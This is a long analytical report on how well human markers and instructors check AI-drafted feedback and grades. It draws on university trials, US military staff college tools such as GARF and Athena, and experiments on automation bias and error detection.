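The assistants found the model stricter than they were, and several preferred it that way. A marker can check the essay for something the model lists as missing, but a wrong "met" gives her no reason to look. "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something," one assistant said. In the car problem, accepting the cosine is therefore a more dangerous error than rejecting a correct sine.

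### Whether the feedback is better

Michigan students who received AI-assisted comments improved their essays more than the others did. Their average score rose from 47 per cent on the first draft to 69 per cent on the revision, while the others' rose from 50 to 67 per cent. After adjustment for the first draft and other differences, the advantage was about 5 percentage points, or roughly two more criteria met. Lu and colleagues report an effect size of 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile.

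However, GPT-4o scored the essays using the same procedure it had used to draft the comments. If it wrongly marked an essay as lacking a point, its comment could lead the student to add that point, and the same model would then give the essay a higher score for it. The expert's marks suggest that the model's scores were reasonably accurate overall, but its mistakes could still have favoured the students who had received its advice. Lu and colleagues used the model partly because the assistants' scores varied so much, and they acknowledge that the result needs confirmation with reliable human scoring.

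The better revisions did not lead to a measurable gain in learning. On an optional quiz the day after the deadline, students averaged 59 per cent with AI-assisted feedback and 56 per cent without it, and the difference disappeared after adjustment. The researchers suggest that one revision gives too little practice with each idea. Some students may also have followed a precise comment without understanding the economics behind it.

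Another model, GPT-4.1, rated 89 per cent of the AI-assisted suggestions and criticisms as specific enough to act on, compared with 76 per cent of those written by assistants working alone. It rated 97.6 per cent of the AI-assisted comments as accurate, compared with 96.0 per cent of the others.

In the machine learning course, students rated the usefulness of comments at 3.48 out of 5 when the assistant had seen a draft and 3.47 when she had not. Three experts, who did not know which comments came from which group, also compared 105 pairs of comments on answers with equal scores. They preferred the comment from the group with drafts in 65 pairs and the other in four, and had no preference in 36. Most preferences were mild, and the usual reason was that the preferred comment was more specific. Only one expert judged each pair.

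### Whether students get more of it

Both trials show that students received more feedback when markers had AI drafts.

| Measure | With AI drafts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan: comments on the first draft of essay 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Michigan: comments on the first draft of essay 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Michigan: words of feedback per essay | 286 | 157 |
| Machine learning: answers that received a comment | 32.5% | 21.7% |
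| Machine learning: answers with mistakes that received a comment | 83.7% | 64.9% |
| Machine learning: answers without mistakes that received a comment | 16.7% | 10.0% |

The machine learning course is the clearer test because comments there were optional. AI drafts raised the share of answers with a comment by 10.8 percentage points. The gain was largest for answers with mistakes, where a comment is most useful. Without drafts, about a third of those answers received a mark but no comment. These figures count answers rather than students, and most students submitted many answers over the semester.

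When a draft was available, assistants used it, with or without changes, in 54.15 per cent of the comments they wrote. They reported writing the rest without it. Seeing the draft may have prompted some assistants to comment, but so may the on-screen message, which differed between the two groups. A reminder alone to comment on wrong answers might therefore achieve part of the gain, but the researchers did not test this.

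Assistants commented less as the semester went on, even when they had AI drafts. On the first homework, they commented on 50 per cent of answers with drafts and 40 per cent without. By the fourth, the shares had fallen to 20.5 and 7.7 per cent. Assistants mentioned competing work and the effort of checking drafts. A college that wants every wrong answer explained will have to require comments and allow time for them.

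### When the draft disputes the mark

A draft can also reveal a marker's mistake. For 3.9 per cent of the answers with drafts (about 55), the machine learning assistants said they would have given a lower grade after reading the draft. One assistant described going back to an answer several times and finding an error they had missed. A marker who had given the car script full marks could notice the cosine in the same way.

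The 3.9 per cent figure is based on the assistants' own reports. Assistants may have accepted some drafts that were wrong, and the figure does not separate those cases from real corrections. When a draft conflicts with a mark, the marker should reopen the script and check the line in question before changing anything.

A second set of marks can be useful for the same reason. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compares a human marker with an AI system on 20 handwritten university exams. After reviewing the grades, the researchers revised seven of the AI's and eleven of the human's. The corrected totals differed by an average of 0.85 marks out of 20, with the AI's slightly higher on average. The marks probably differed more before the review, so a college that uses such a system without one should not rely on the corrected figure.

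Marking everything twice takes time, so some courses let the AI mark first. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) reports on a machine learning course with 24 students in which AI graded four programming assessments for credit and instructors reviewed every score before release. They had fewer than 100 submissions to review over the semester. In a course the size of Michigan's, instructors would have to review more than 1,300 essays and would find it harder to give each proposed score the same attention.

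### Whether marking takes less time

Neither randomised trial found that AI saved time. At Michigan, assistants spent about as long on each essay with FeedbackWriter as without it, measured from their first action on the essay to their last. They produced more feedback in that time, but a department could not have employed fewer assistants. Some assistants still described the tool as quicker, so a college should measure marking time instead of relying on staff impressions.

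In the machine learning course, drafts added an average of 10.55 seconds per answer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.35 to 18.76) to the feedback stage, which began when the assistant clicked "Done Grading". Over the 1,410 answers with drafts, that would total about four hours, shared among 11 people. Most of the uncertainty comes from the third homework, where the difference was 24.5 seconds. It was just under six seconds on each of the other three, so a few very long pauses may have raised the average.

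The timer may also have missed work in the group without drafts. Comments there averaged about 116 characters and took 8.3 seconds, which is much faster than most people type. Assistants probably pasted some of these comments or wrote them before clicking the button, so the true extra time could be smaller than 10.55 seconds. The trial still gives no evidence that drafts save time.

Claims of large time savings can rest on assumptions. *Edhivo* (2026), a paper by the developers of an assessment platform, states that the software saves more than eight hours on a 200-student assessment even when a human audits the AI's work. The calculation assumes that unaided marking takes five minutes per student and auditing takes two and a half. A marker who reads the whole script before looking at the proposed grade may need the full five minutes, which would eliminate the saving.

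### Feedback that no marker checked

Giving students AI feedback that no marker has checked saves time and makes individual feedback possible in courses that could not otherwise offer it. In the Munich mock exam in January 2024, 70 students from a statistics course of about 300 answered up to 38 questions and received GPT-4's comments unchecked. Herklotz and colleagues later found an error rate of about 7 per cent, using a broad definition of error that included anything likely to confuse a first-semester student, even a mistranslated word.

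Errors were more common in comments to the students who most needed help. About 11 per cent of comments on incorrect answers contained an error, compared with 2.6 per cent of those on correct answers. Explanations also varied between students who made the same mistake. When several left out the mode from the measures of central tendency, some got an explanation of the concept and another did not. A marker who reads one script at a time could easily miss this unequal treatment.

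In the end-of-course survey, 93 per cent of respondents who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful. This is good evidence that students welcomed the feedback, but not that it was correct. The exam showed that a model can give every participant individual comments in a course that usually has none, and roughly how many errors those comments contained. It had no comparison group with human feedback, so it cannot show that AI feedback is better than a marker's.

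A lecturer would have found many of the Munich errors with modest effort by checking the comments by question instead of by student. Two questions accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. On one, the model kept using the outdated table, which spoiled almost half of the comments on that question. On the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable for whether a household had children as the number of children 30 times. If the lecturer had read five random comments on each question, 190 in all, she would have had about a 3 per cent chance of missing the table error. After finding it, she could have corrected the instructions and regenerated all the comments on that question.

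Reading a sample of five comments per question would miss most isolated errors. If one of 70 comments is wrong, the lecturer has a 7 per cent chance of seeing it. In Munich, 19 of the 38 questions had between one and five faulty comments. To catch such errors, a college would need someone to read every comment before release, or at least every comment on an incorrect answer. In Munich, checking only the comments on incorrect answers would have meant reading about 1,240 comments instead of 2,389.

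## How military colleges check AI-assisted courses and grading

A military instructor who checks AI-drafted feedback has much the same task as a civilian marker but works under different rules. The armed forces decide which AI tools staff may use and what information they may enter into them. Official manuals often define the correct answer, and graduates may later act on that answer in situations where a mistake can injure people.

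Staff at the US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, have published accounts of several AI tools they use. The college's main course lasts ten months and admits about 1,200 students a year, according to Cupp (2025) in *Teaching Professional Military Education Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Army majors must complete the course to qualify for promotion to lieutenant colonel.

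### Approved platforms and restricted information

The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping CamoGPT, a chatbot for Army personnel, in 2024. Cupp calls it the authorised tool for course development at the college. It uses retrieval-augmented generation on documents that users upload. In January 2026 the Army said it would keep CamoGPT but return it to research and development, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*. By then, a newer Army workspace offered more than 23 commercial models.

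The Pentagon launched its own platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. The Department of War counted more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026. A few weeks later, a senior official said the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

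Platform approval covers data security, not the accuracy of replies. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT keeps data inside its own environment and does not use it to train models. When the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, it claimed that retrieval and Google searches dramatically reduce the risk of hallucinations, but it gave no figure.

Marine Corps University limits what staff may enter even into GenAI.mil, an approved platform. They may enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material that is not secret but has limits on who may see it. They may not enter classified material, health records or information that identifies a person, and violations can bring criminal or civil penalties. An instructor who wants AI comments on an essay would therefore have to remove the student's name first.

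Published descriptions of CamoGPT differ on what information it can handle and how much it learned from Army material. Cupp says it can process controlled information, while DefenseScoop says it also handles some classified information. An instructor should ask the security office what information it may process, and can upload the current manual to avoid depending on what the model learned.

The rules on restricted information also make checking harder. A university lecturer who doubts an AI-written explanation can send it to a colleague at another university or try the question on a different chatbot, but an instructor who teaches from restricted documents can consult only people and systems with permission to see them. The military's senior authority on bomb disposal technology has warned technicians not to upload closely guarded technical material to AI models, even on Pentagon platforms,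 according to DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine*. A model asked about bomb disposal would have to answer without the most important documents, and a wrong answer could kill someone. A college should keep AI drafts out of such lessons.

### Official doctrine and line-by-line review

Doctrine is the armed forces' official guidance on how to operate, which they publish in manuals. The right answer to a question about doctrine can change on the day the Army issues a new edition, unlike the car's speed at the bottom of the driveway in the physics problem, which is always 11.6 metres per second.

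Written doctrine makes some checks easier. If an instructor and a model disagree about how the Army defines a term, the instructor can look it up in the manual, but the manual has to be current. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes an AI-generated question for a doctrine test that relied on an outdated manual. The test writer noticed only because he or she was an expert on the topic. Comparing the question with its source manual would not have exposed the error, because the two matched.

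Doctrine also doesn't fully determine how good an officer's work is. A plan can follow the manual and still be poor, and an officer who argues that a manual is out of date may deserve a high mark. Staff college essays usually test that kind of judgement, so an instructor who checks only whether the model's comments agree with doctrine leaves out the harder task of checking whether they assess the officer's judgement well.

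A wrong lesson can also cause harm outside the classroom. Suppose AI-written notes understate how many railway wagons a brigade needs to move its vehicles to a port. A graduate who relies on that figure in a real deployment could leave a unit overseas without its equipment. None of the published cases from Fort Leavenworth documents such harm, but the possibility is a good reason to review operational content more strictly than discussion questions.

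The U.S. Army's general rule, *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), requires a "robust review process" for generative AI tools because they can invent facts. It says the process "may include" human expertise, so, read literally, it does not require human involvement.

The Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate, which writes the manuals and is also at Fort Leavenworth, follows a stricter rule. Its director, Richard Creed, told Stenson, "Humans will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy." Each of the directorate's divisions is to have one person with advanced training in AI tools, while everyone else learns the basics. Creed compares this to teaching all soldiers first aid and giving each platoon a medic. He says the rule works only if "your people know their business". The AI specialist may not know the subject,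 so somebody else may have to judge whether a line is right.

The most common error the writers catch is an invented source. In Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, gives the example of a 1994 journal article by a Colonel Jones that turns out not to exist. A reviewer can check for this quickly by looking for the article in the journal. Checking whether the model has misunderstood a real article takes longer, because the reviewer has to read it.

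Reading every line is practical for the directorate because it keeps little AI text. McMahan's colleagues once asked a tool to develop an idea, got three paragraphs and kept one sentence. Checking a whole course this way would take far longer. Andrew Powell, whose company Ethos sells AI training tools, says in *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* that AI can turn an 800-page technical manual into a course in minutes, with human experts validating the content. At two minutes a page, an expert would need nearly 27 hours just to read the manual once.

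Line-by-line review also covers only what the model wrote. McMahan sometimes gives a model 10, 20 or 30 reports and asks what they have in common. A reviewer could confirm every line of the answer without learning that the model had left out a report that contradicted that answer. If an error gets into a published manual, every college that checks its teaching against doctrine will accept the error as correct.

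### Summaries in the contested logistics elective

In April and May 2025, the staff college ran an elective called *Contested Logistics in the Homeland*. It teaches officers to move a division, about 20,000 soldiers and 5,700 pieces of equipment, from its American base to a port and overseas while an enemy interferes. The course team used CamoGPT to plan the curriculum, design exercise scenarios, write discussion questions and condense several readings of 100 to 150 pages into summaries of four or five pages. The main worry about the course is that CamoGPT may have left out material.

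According to Cupp, the elective has only 24 contact hours and students read for about 45 minutes before each session, so none of them were going to read 150 pages. He argues that the summaries let students cover more material and understand it more deeply.

The evidence for this is a survey of the 12 students in the first class. All agreed or strongly agreed that the course had met their expectations and had covered the facts, assumptions and main tasks of contested logistics. These results are good, but they concern the whole course, which also included a multi-day exercise in which students played both sides. A student who has read only the summary cannot easily judge its accuracy. Cupp does not report how many errors the summaries contained or whether anyone compared them with the originals.

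The team rejected some of CamoGPT's suggestions for the first exercise because they fell outside the course. Cupp also writes that a person must monitor and correct the tool. Neither the rejections nor this principle gives an error rate.

A summary of this length keeps 3 to 5 per cent of the original's pages. An instructor who knows the original can probably spot a false statement in the summary within minutes, but to find out what is missing, she has to go back to the original and decide what else the students needed. For example, if a report recommends a rail route and warns 60 pages later that one bridge on the route cannot carry tanks, a summary could include the recommendation and omit the warning without saying anything false.

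After the first class, students asked for more on the defence industry, domestic infrastructure and how the Army plans to limit enemy interference, and the team addressed these requests in the second class. The original readings may not have covered those topics, or the summaries may have dropped them. The college cannot tell which without comparing the two.

This comparison need not take long. Before looking at CamoGPT's summary, an instructor could list the five or six points students must take from the reading, then check how many the summary includes. She could also have the model give a page number for every claim and check a sample against the original. The review chain Norman and Lacy recommend would add a recorded approval by a subject-matter expert. For some readings, ten pages chosen by the instructor from the original may work better than any summary, because students would then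 read the author's own caveats.

### GARF, which comments but does not grade

The college's Guided Analytical Recommended Feedback tool, or GARF, comments on essays. Thomas Crowson and Forrest Woolley of the college designed it and began a pilot in August 2025. The software receives the student's paper along with the lesson plans, readings and marking criteria for that part of the course. It produces two or three pages on the essay's strengths and weaknesses in about six seconds, but doesn't propose a grade.

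Woolley set out the instructor's duties in Brushwood (2025), *U.S. Army Command and General Staff College Quality Assurance Office*. The instructor has to read GARF's feedback, review the paper, adjust the feedback and then decide the grade. This procedure is more specific than a general duty to evaluate AI output. Its weakness is that the instructor reads two or three pages of criticism before opening the essay, whereas the assistants in the machine learning course saw a draft only after entering a mark. Withholding a grade helps only a little, because three pages of mostly weaknesses already suggest one.

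If an officer cites the newest edition of a manual while the course materials still contain the old one, GARF could wrongly report a doctrinal error. An instructor who had read the essay first might remember the citation as correct, but one who started with GARF's comment would have to notice the conflict and look it up.

In *Achieving Cognitive Overmatch Through Human-AI Teaming*, Crowson, McConnell and Woolley make the college's most prominent claim, that graders in two distance-learning courses marked 57 per cent more work in one month than their monthly average over the previous five months. Fewer people were marking that month because a government shutdown had sent the civilian faculty home.

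GARF may well have helped, but how much it helped can't be worked out from the figure. Instructors facing a backlog may have worked longer hours or written less feedback of their own. More students may have handed in essays that month. The shutdown also changed who was marking, and the remaining officers may have been faster or more lenient than the absent civilians. In a fair test, some of the officers would have marked without GARF in the same month.

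Brushwood also reports that GARF cut the time to analyse and grade papers by about 55 per cent. With constant staff hours, graders could then finish 122 per cent more papers. The 55 per cent cut is consistent with the earlier figure if total marking hours fell by about 29 per cent during the test. That is plausible with the civilians away, but neither account reports the hours.

The 55 per cent time saving also contrasts with the randomised university trials, which found none. GARF's longer drafts could explain part of the difference, because they leave an instructor less to write, but instructors may also have checked less. A 55 per cent saving would cut the time spent on a paper from 30 minutes to 13 and a half. If the essay takes six minutes to read and GARF's draft takes four, the instructor has three and a half minutes left to verify the comments, rewrite them and decide the grade.

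The accuracy claim is the hardest to interpret. Brushwood says that GARF's assessments "have been found to be 90-95% accurate", without explaining who judged them or how. If the figure means that 5 to 10 per cent of essays get faulty feedback, 960 to 1,920 of the roughly 19,200 essays the college grades each year would be affected. If it refers to individual statements and a draft contains 20 of them, the average draft would have one or two errors. An instructor could skim most drafts in the first case but would need to expect a mistake in nearly every one in the second.

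Crowson and Woolley have an obvious interest in GARF's success, and its evaluators have close ties to them. Woolley directs the college's Quality Assurance Office, and Crowson works in the Department of Distance Education, which tested the software. *Beyond the Grade* (2026), a later Small Wars Journal article by the same three men, claims measurable gains in depth, relevance and consistency but includes no measurements. Someone from outside both offices should repeat the test.

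Crowson and colleagues also recommend GARF as a way for new instructors to learn what good feedback looks like. New instructors need examples because many have long operational experience but little practice in marking essays. But an instructor who learns the standard from GARF has no other standard to judge it by. Crowson told Brushwood that GARF becomes powerful when a "seasoned military professional" uses it. Before seeing GARF's comments, new instructors should mark a few essays alone and compare their own comments with an experienced colleague's.

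### Athena's grades for 50 exams

Athena, a different tool at the same college, does propose grades. Anthony Joyce, an Army officer who heads digital education and faculty development there, describes it in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He also co-founded an AI company in 2023. Joyce argues that the armed forces should test AI on essays before they let it advise commanders on whom to attack, and that instructors should practise questioning its advice where the stakes are low.

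Athena graded 50 exams that faculty had already marked. Its grade was within five percentage points of the faculty member's on 42 of them (84 per cent), and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 2.6 points. Joyce calls the test blind. A strength of the test is that Athena's grades could not have influenced the faculty's, because the faculty marked first.

With only 50 exams, the true share of Athena's grades within five points of the faculty's could plausibly be from about 71 to 92 per cent. A larger problem is that Joyce does not report how widely the faculty's grades were spread. Suppose they averaged 87 and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which would put about two-thirds of them between 83.5 and 90.5. A program that gave every exam 87 without reading it would then come within five points about 85 per cent of the time, with an average difference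 of 2.8. Athena's results would be hardly better than that program's. The same results would be impressive if the faculty's grades ranged from 60 to 98.

Joyce also gives no figure for how closely two faculty members agree on the same exam. He rightly says that a grader can differ from one hour to the next, but he illustrates this with morning coffee and fatigue rather than data from exams marked by two people. If two instructors usually come within five points of each other on 95 per cent of exams, Athena is a less reliable second marker than a colleague, but if they do so on only 70 per cent, Athena agrees with them more closely than they agree with each other. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), from a university bioinformatics course, does include human teaching assistants as a benchmark for the six models it compares.

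The eight exams on which the grades differed by more than five points deserve the most attention. Athena may have misread them, or the faculty member may have been tired when marking them. A third person could grade those eight without seeing either grade. The college could also have a second instructor mark all 50 to show how much two human graders differ. The military colleges have some of the means to do this. In the workshop *Beyond the Red Pen*, Ihme, an Army War College professor, teaches faculty how to calibrate their use of marking criteria.

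Even then, the test would evaluate Athena's grades, not how well instructors oversee them. Joyce's stated aim is to train instructors to spot bias and overrule the machine, but no instructor in this experiment saw a recommendation to accept or reject. To measure oversight, the college would have to show instructors a set of proposed grades, some deliberately wrong, and count how many of the errors they corrected.

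Athena's most convincing contribution was identifying exam questions that conflicted with their marking criteria. Students had already complained about these conflicts in surveys, and the faculty revised the material for the following year. An instructor can verify such a finding in a minute by comparing the two passages, without relying on Athena's judgement.

### Fifty simulated graders are not fifty opinions

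To reflect the variety among human markers, the developers then had Athena simulate 50 faculty members, split evenly among five types: those who apply the criteria exactly, those who care most about the overall argument, those who insist on doctrine, strict graders and lenient graders. The instructor saw the whole range of grades. Joyce calls this a "council of peers" and says that disagreement within it measures uncertainty.

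Averaging graders' scores reduces error only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes, and the same is true of adding a second expert reviewer. Suppose each grader's typical error is σ points and any two graders' errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The typical error of the average of *n* graders is then σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). Adding graders shrinks only the second term under the square root. The table assumes a typical error of four points and, for the simulated graders, a correlation of 0.8. The college has not published the real values.

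| Graders in the average | Typical error if independent | Typical error if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 50 | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 0.4 points | 3.6 points |

A high correlation is likely because all 50 graders are the same model reading the same essay and course materials. If the model treats a superseded manual as current, the doctrinal stickler will penalise a student who cites the new one, and the other 49 graders have no better information.

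The spread of grades is also less informative than it looks. The developers told some graders to be strict and others to be lenient, so the council's grades will differ for almost any essay. If ten lenient graders propose an A and the rest a B, the difference may reflect only those instructions. The average also depends on the mix of graders, so replacing the ten strict graders with lenient ones would raise it even if the essay stayed the same.

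An instructor can still use the council's comments as arguments to check. For example, if a grader writes that the thesis is strong but paragraph four misstates the commander's intent, she can check both claims. For this purpose, five graders that give written reasons are more useful than 50 that give only scores.

The developers later ran a second copy of Athena on another company's model, for a total of 100 graders, and noticed subtle but significant differences between the two sets. This was better than adding more characters to the first model. If errors had a correlation of 0.5 across the two models and 0.8 within each, the second model would reduce the typical error in the table from 3.6 points to about 3.2. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* similarly suggests that GenAI.mil users can now get a first, second and third opinion.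 If all three models worked from the same outdated document, their agreement would not be reassuring, and a second human marker who knows the current manual would be a better check.

### Students as reviewers in a wargame

In a one-day planning exercise in November 2025, Joyce and a fellow instructor had students check an AI tool's output. Five students and instructors had built the tool in a little over a week and given it joint doctrine and material on enemy forces. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that 32 students tested their plans against it. They first had two hours of instruction, including how to override its outputs.

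On each turn, the students entered their moves and received about a page and a half on the results. They discussed it, sent back clarifications and moved on after about 20 minutes. They completed nine turns, compared with about two in a day of a traditional game with dice.

More turns gave the students more practice, and an error in a classroom game harms nobody. But the software's results were difficult to check, because students can't look up whether an imaginary enemy would have sunk a particular ship the way they can look up a claim about doctrine. Hauck does not report how often students overrode the software or whether their instructors thought they were right to. Instructors could easily test whether students catch errors by planting an impossible result in one turn, such as a unit that crosses an ocean overnight, and seeing which group objects.

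### Other military colleges

Accounts from other colleges are less detailed. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* states that instructors supervise every output in the college's AI pilots but does not explain how. Its two interviewees represent technology companies and are not instructors at the college.

Comparable cases from Canadian or British military colleges are hard to find, though the colleges may be doing similar work without publishing it. *A Modern Frankenstein* discusses whether students at the Canadian Forces College will use ChatGPT to cheat or to avoid thinking, but it does not describe staff checking AI-written lessons or grades. Canada's defence department includes training in its AI strategy. A supplier quoted by Halldale, a publisher on military training, says users are asking for AI tools for training but most investment has gone into research and development.

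## How many errors human reviewers catch

A college may know that a person approved every reply its AI tutor sent without knowing how many of those replies were wrong. That number depends on how often the model makes errors, how much of its output staff read, and what share of the errors they notice in what they read.

### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose a model drafts *N* replies and a share *e* of them are wrong. Staff read a share *c* of the drafts before they go out and notice a share *d* of the errors in what they read, which is the detection rate. The drafts contain *N* × *e* errors, and staff catch a share *c* × *d* of those. The number of errors that reach students is therefore

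*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

If 2 per cent of 10,000 replies are wrong, there are 200 errors. Staff who read 30 per cent of the replies see about 60 of the errors, and if they notice 60 per cent of those, they correct 36. If staff review replies before they are sent, the other 164 errors reach students. If the AI tutor answers students directly and staff review the replies afterwards, all 200 errors reach students and 164 are never corrected.

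| Share of replies read | Share of errors noticed | Errors left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 164 |
| 30% | 90% | 146 |
| 60% | 60% | 128 |
| 100% | 60% | 80 |

Reading more carefully catches few additional errors if most of the AI tutor's replies go unread. Even a reviewer who reads every reply but misses four in ten errors misses 80 out of 200.

The calculation assumes that staff choose replies at random, but they can catch more errors by reading the replies most likely to contain them. In the Munich mock exam, comments on incorrect answers made up 52 per cent of all comments but 137 of the 167 faulty ones that Herklotz and colleagues found. A lecturer with a 60 per cent detection rate who read a random 52 per cent of the comments would miss about 115 of the faulty ones. If she read the same number of comments but chose only those on incorrect answers, she would miss about 85.

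A college can use its logs to find what share of AI drafts reviewers read, if the logs record more than clicks, and can estimate the drafts' error rate by auditing a random sample. The share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch is harder to measure, because someone has to identify the wrong drafts independently of the reviewer. Most studies of AI-drafted feedback instead report how often staff accepted the drafts.

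### What 117 teachers did with 1,349 drafts

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 AI drafts that 117 teachers reviewed on Tutoria, a feedback platform. The teachers sent 77.8 per cent of them unchanged. That figure pools Brazilian high-school chemistry classes, an experiment with university instructors in introductory computer science, and extracurricular computing questions, so it is not an acceptance rate for universities alone.

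Just under half of the teachers never changed a draft, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds or more. But teachers reviewed only 11.5 drafts each on average, and the number varied so much that many of those who changed nothing probably saw just a few. Before the model wrote each draft, the teacher told it whether the student's answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect. These labels should have prevented many drafts that praised wrong answers, and may partly explain the high acceptance rate.

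Teachers may accept a draft because it is good or because they were inattentive, and the acceptance rate does not show which. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain an error. One group of teachers notices every error and also rewrites 13.6 per cent of the sound drafts to improve the style. Another group notices no errors but rewrites 24.7 per cent of the sound drafts. Both groups accept 77.8 per cent of all drafts.

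Borchers and colleagues themselves warn against equating acceptance with agreement, since a teacher may accept a draft because she is short of time or because editing takes effort. Counting corrections doesn't measure how many errors reviewers miss either. The Michigan markers reversed about three of FeedbackWriter's judgements per essay, so they were clearly reading, but they may have left an unknown number of wrong judgements in place.

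### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure detection by including known errors in the suggestions they give reviewers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Knows Best?* with 47 trained tutors, whose average age was 22, and 48 people recruited online. After a short lesson on effective praise, participants judged whether examples of a tutor's praise were effective. GPT-4 had labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers chose examples so that four in every 20 labels were wrong. The table shows how often people judged those four examples correctly.

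| What the participant saw | Trained tutors | People recruited online |
|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 48.4% | 46.4% |
| Wrong AI label | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Wrong AI label with written reasons | 25.0% | 20.3% |

The tutors found these examples hard even without AI, but they did worse when shown the wrong label. Written explanations made the errors more persuasive, although they are supposed to help people judge a machine's advice. If the tutors caught the same 34 per cent of errors in the 10,000 replies, they would miss 132 of the 200 even if they read every reply.

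The formula also assumes that reviewers add no errors, but in this experiment they did. In a typical batch of 20, tutors who saw only the labels corrected between one and two of the four wrong ones but rejected about three of the 16 correct ones. This left about six errors, whereas accepting every label would have left four. Chen and colleagues ask whether people are needed for such decisions. The finding is a good reason not to have reviewers overrule a fairly accurate model on matters of taste. It applies less to the car problem, where a reviewer who suspects an error can check the answer by working out the speed.

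In a larger experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one piece of student work with a deliberately wrong proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could work out the fair mark from a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the 5, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

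When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought an AI had proposed the 5, and 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22 per cent. When the 5 was too generous, the average distance was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague label, and the label made no clear difference.

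The size of the gaps under both labels is more worrying than the 22 per cent figure, which gets the most attention. The suggested mark was three points off, and although the teachers had what amounted to an answer key, their marks were on average still about half as far from the fair mark as the suggestion was. These averages don't show how many teachers caught the error, because half could have corrected the mark completely while the rest left it alone, or all of them could have moved it halfway. The experiment also had no group that marked without a suggestion, so it cannot show how much of the gap the suggested 5 caused. A registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to include such a group, along with teachers who use a deliberately harsh AI assistant.

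Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the wrong figures themselves. The workers caught 82 per cent of slips such as swapped digits, about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong table cell, and only 31 per cent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted as an emission.

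A similar difference is likely in teaching, although the task was not educational and the workers were not specialists. A careful reader can catch a driveway of 200 metres instead of 20 by comparing two numbers, but has to understand the forces to catch cos 20° instead of sin 20°. A college that tests its reviewers only with misspellings and wrong dates will therefore overestimate how well they catch false explanations.

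### Why people follow a wrong suggestion

The trained tutors judged the same kind of example less well after seeing a wrong label, as would be expected from automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that people may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own. It adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result.

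Expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. An AI tutor that performs well in the first weeks of term could likewise give its reviewers a reason to trust its later answers.

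A reviewer can also be influenced by a suggestion she rejects. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, measures it by asking people for their own estimate before they see the AI's. It then divides the distance they moved by the sum of that distance and their remaining distance from the AI's estimate. Suppose a marker would give the car script four marks out of five, sees the model's proposed zero and settles on three. She moved one mark and is still three away from the model's mark, so her score is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25. A score of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

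The study also defines automation bias narrowly. A case counts only if the person's own estimate was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong. A college could use the same definition to tell markers who do not know the physics from those who know it but defer to the model, because the two groups need different help.

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* warns that the extra work of rejecting a suggestion makes accepting it more attractive. Beck and colleagues tested a version of this and found that workers rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one. They let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no measurable difference.

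Reviewers' attitudes to AI mattered more than money. Among the workers who had answered an earlier survey, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. In the Greek experiment, the AI label made a clear difference to harsh marks among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences between groups because some of the estimates overlap. Even so, a department should hesitate before making its most enthusiastic AI user the only person who checks the AI's work.

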